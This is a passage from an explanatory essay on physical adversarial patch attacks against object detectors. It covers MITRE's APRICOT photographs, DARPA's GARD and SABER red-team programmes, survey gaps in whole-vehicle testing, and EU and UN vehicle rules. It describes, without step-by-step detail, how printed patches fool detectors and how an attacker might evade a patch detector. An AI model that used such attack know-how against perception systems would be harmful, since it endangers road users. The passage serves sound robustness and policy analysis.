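Printed patches therefore still worked in photographs taken by strangers, which supports premise 2, but far less often than the 3D-printed turtle or the stop-sign posters. They usually worked even less often on a detector other than the one they were computed for. Patches computed for Faster R-CNN never made SSD report the intended object, but patches computed for SSD worked 14% of the time on Faster R-CNN, more often than on SSD itself.

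The whole drop can't be attributed to printing and photography, because the photographed patches were also smaller. They typically filled about 2% of the picture, while the pasted ones filled between 5% and 25%. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, those made for Faster R-CNN produced the intended object in 7% of pasted pictures and 15% of photographs. For this detector, size seems to explain most of the drop in the targeted rate, but it can't explain the drop in the untargeted rate, because small pasted patches had a rate of 80% and small photographed ones had a rate of 41%.

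The untargeted success rates also lack a control. Square patches often made the detectors report a kite, a book or a television, and round ones a frisbee or an umbrella. A plain piece of brightly coloured card might do the same, but Braunegg and colleagues give no success rate for one.

### Finding the patches

The MITRE team also asked whether patches strong enough to survive photography are easy to spot. They trained a detector to find adversarial patches by pasting patches of their own into ordinary photographs, then ran it on APRICOT. As a check, they trained another version on squares and circles of random noise, which contain no attack at all:

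| Training patches | Average precision, also trained on ordinary objects | Average precision, trained on patches alone |
|---|---|---|
| Strong adversarial patches | 94.3 | 73.9 |
| Random noise | 93.6 | 47.8 |

Among detectors that also learned to recognise ordinary objects, the one that had never seen an adversarial patch did almost as well as the one trained on them. This counts somewhat against premise 4, because learning what normal objects look like helped most. Among detectors that learned about patches alone, training on real attacks helped a great deal.

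Neither result shows that the method would stop a determined attacker. Braunegg and colleagues expect that someone with full access to the patch detector could evade it, perhaps by using colours and textures closer to those of natural scenes.

The patches in APRICOT's photographs never change, so the collection can't show whether a defence would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. *Segment and Complete* (2021), which introduced the defence SAC, reports that it works on APRICOT and adds hand-drawn outlines of the patches for other researchers to use. SAC later failed against adaptive attacks and adversarial clothes. APRICOT can reveal that a defence fails on real photographs, but success on it is much weaker evidence that the defence works.

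### What became of GARD

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said DARPA had given some of the programme's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads the use of AI in the armed forces. As an example of the danger, Turek described a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

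Turek called GARD's defences state of the art, but the article gives no figures for them. The programme's page, DARPA's *GARD*, lists the testbed, toolbox, photographs and exercises, but doesn't say whether any defence reached the 0.95 that DARPA had asked for. The record shows that GARD produced shared tools and that a military office received some of them. Showing that military systems became harder to fool would require attacking the same system before and after it received a new defence.

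The testing software has continued beyond the programme. Two Six Technologies' *Armory-library* describes a version for general users that installs with a single command, and credits a US Army contract as well as the DARPA one.

### An agency that wants to know if the attacks work

DARPA announced its closest follow-on programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), in March 2025. It funds a red team, a group that attacks a system as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. According to DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, researchers have mostly tested adversarial patches and similar attacks under unusually well-controlled conditions, and these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", so the risk to battlefield systems is largely unknown.

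In 2019, when GARD began, DARPA presented the stop-sign attack as likely to cause a disaster. In 2025 it was paying people to find out how much harm such attacks can do. The two positions are compatible, since it can make sense to prepare for a danger before measuring it. But because DARPA did not yet know the extent of the harm in 2025, its funding of GARD is no evidence for premise 3.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes tests that measure how a whole machine behaves. A red team will try to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a goal and to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. Each exercise lasts nine months. The first uses only existing attacks, to provide a baseline, and three more follow with new attacks.

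The attackers start without passwords or model weights and have to obtain any they need themselves. They may print patches, break into computers or jam sensors, but the effect must come through the AI, so taking over the steering directly doesn't count. The ground vehicle will probably have cameras, thermal sensors, LiDAR, radar and satellite positioning, so a sticker that fools one camera may achieve nothing.

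DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme "is not interested in defense", although its red team will tell the systems' developers what it finds. The red team will also try different levels of access, from full knowledge of the model (white-box access) to almost none. Comparing the results could show how much most published work overstates the danger by assuming white-box access.

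The public may never see that comparison, because taking part in the exercises requires a security clearance and DARPA must approve any publication in advance. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives the programme's length as 24 months. Proposals were due in May 2025, so it should run until at least the middle of 2027.

### Many attacks, few defences

Academic research on self-driving cars had a similar gap between testing components and testing whole vehicles. For their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues searched the leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics from 2017 to 2021, and added a few well-known papers from elsewhere. They found 53 papers on attacks that could plausibly work against a real driving system, or on defences against such attacks. Of these, 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented effective new defences,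 with at least three presenting both.

More than 86% of the work concerned perception, mostly camera-based. None of it attacked the software that predicts what other road users will do or plans the car's path. Two thirds of the attacks assumed a white-box attacker.

The most important gap for premise 3 was in testing. Only 25.4% of the survey's entries (16 of 63, with some papers counted more than once) tested the whole driving system. For camera-based object detection, the most heavily studied part, the share was 7.4%. By contrast, all the attack papers in drone security research tested the whole system, as did 94% of those in speech recognition research.

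Cost and effort explain part of this. Shen and colleagues put the price of a suitable self-driving test vehicle at about $250,000, and adapting a simulator takes a lot of work. They built their test platform, PASS, so that other teams could share that work.

The surveys also described the shortage of defences as a serious problem. In drone security, 49% of the work was on defence. Of the eight papers on driving that included defences, only three tested them against an adaptive attack, and none offered a certified defence.

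However, the figure of eight understates how much defence research existed, because the survey counted only defences designed for attacks on driving systems and left out general work on image classification. It therefore excluded rectangle training and the early patch proofs, although a carmaker might well use their ideas.

### Has the balance changed?

More recent surveys give only a partial answer. Khan and colleagues' 2026 review covers 48 papers published between 2019 and 2025, selected from 124 candidates. They chose papers based on the attacks described, so the review can't show whether defence research has caught up. They recorded whether each study used a simulator, recorded data or the real world, but a study can use a real road and still test only a detector. Their figures therefore can't be compared with the 25.4%.

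Attacks on sensor fusion have received more attention. Shen and colleagues list two attacks on systems that combine camera and LiDAR data to detect objects, and Khan and colleagues count six attacks on sensor fusion over a longer period.

The 2022 survey includes a defence from 2021 that checks whether a car's sensors agree with each other by comparing LiDAR with a pair of cameras, so Khan and colleagues go too far in reporting an absence of such defences. The 2021 defence was too slow to keep up with the sensors, which may be one reason such defences are rare.

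Individual studies suggest that testing has improved since 2022. Researchers have run redesigned stop-sign attacks through full driving simulations and driven production cars past signs with stickers on them. They have also developed more defences, and by 2025 Zheng and colleagues had compared 11 defences against patch attacks alone. These examples show that work on whole-system tests and defences has grown, but not whether either now makes up a larger share of the field.

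### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the law that comes closest to the stop-sign argument. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It doesn't mention printed patches or require a physical test.

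Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars. They are covered by the EU's existing vehicle law, and the Act requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Most of the high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates matter less for cars than the content and timing of future vehicle rules.

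Since July 2024, the EU has required all new cars to meet UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, but the United States does not apply it. Before a type of vehicle is approved, the manufacturer must assess the risks to it, protect it against them and carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing" of the protections. The threats listed in the regulation mainly concern servers, wireless connections and software updates. The entry closest to a road sign altered with stickers covers false sensor information, and its example is a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could decide that stickers are a risk worth testing, but the regulation doesn't specify such a test.

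ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It helps manufacturers show that a car will stay safe when its AI performs badly for any reason. This aim is closer to resilience than to robustness against a particular attack. The specification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, also voluntary, gives companies and regulators common names for attacks and defences but sets no minimum level of robustness for products.

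Together, the four documents show that European lawmakers and standards bodies now treat attacks on AI as something to plan for, but none of them requires a manufacturer to test a camera with a printed adversarial example. A European car can therefore get cybersecurity approval without having been driven past a stop sign altered with stickers.
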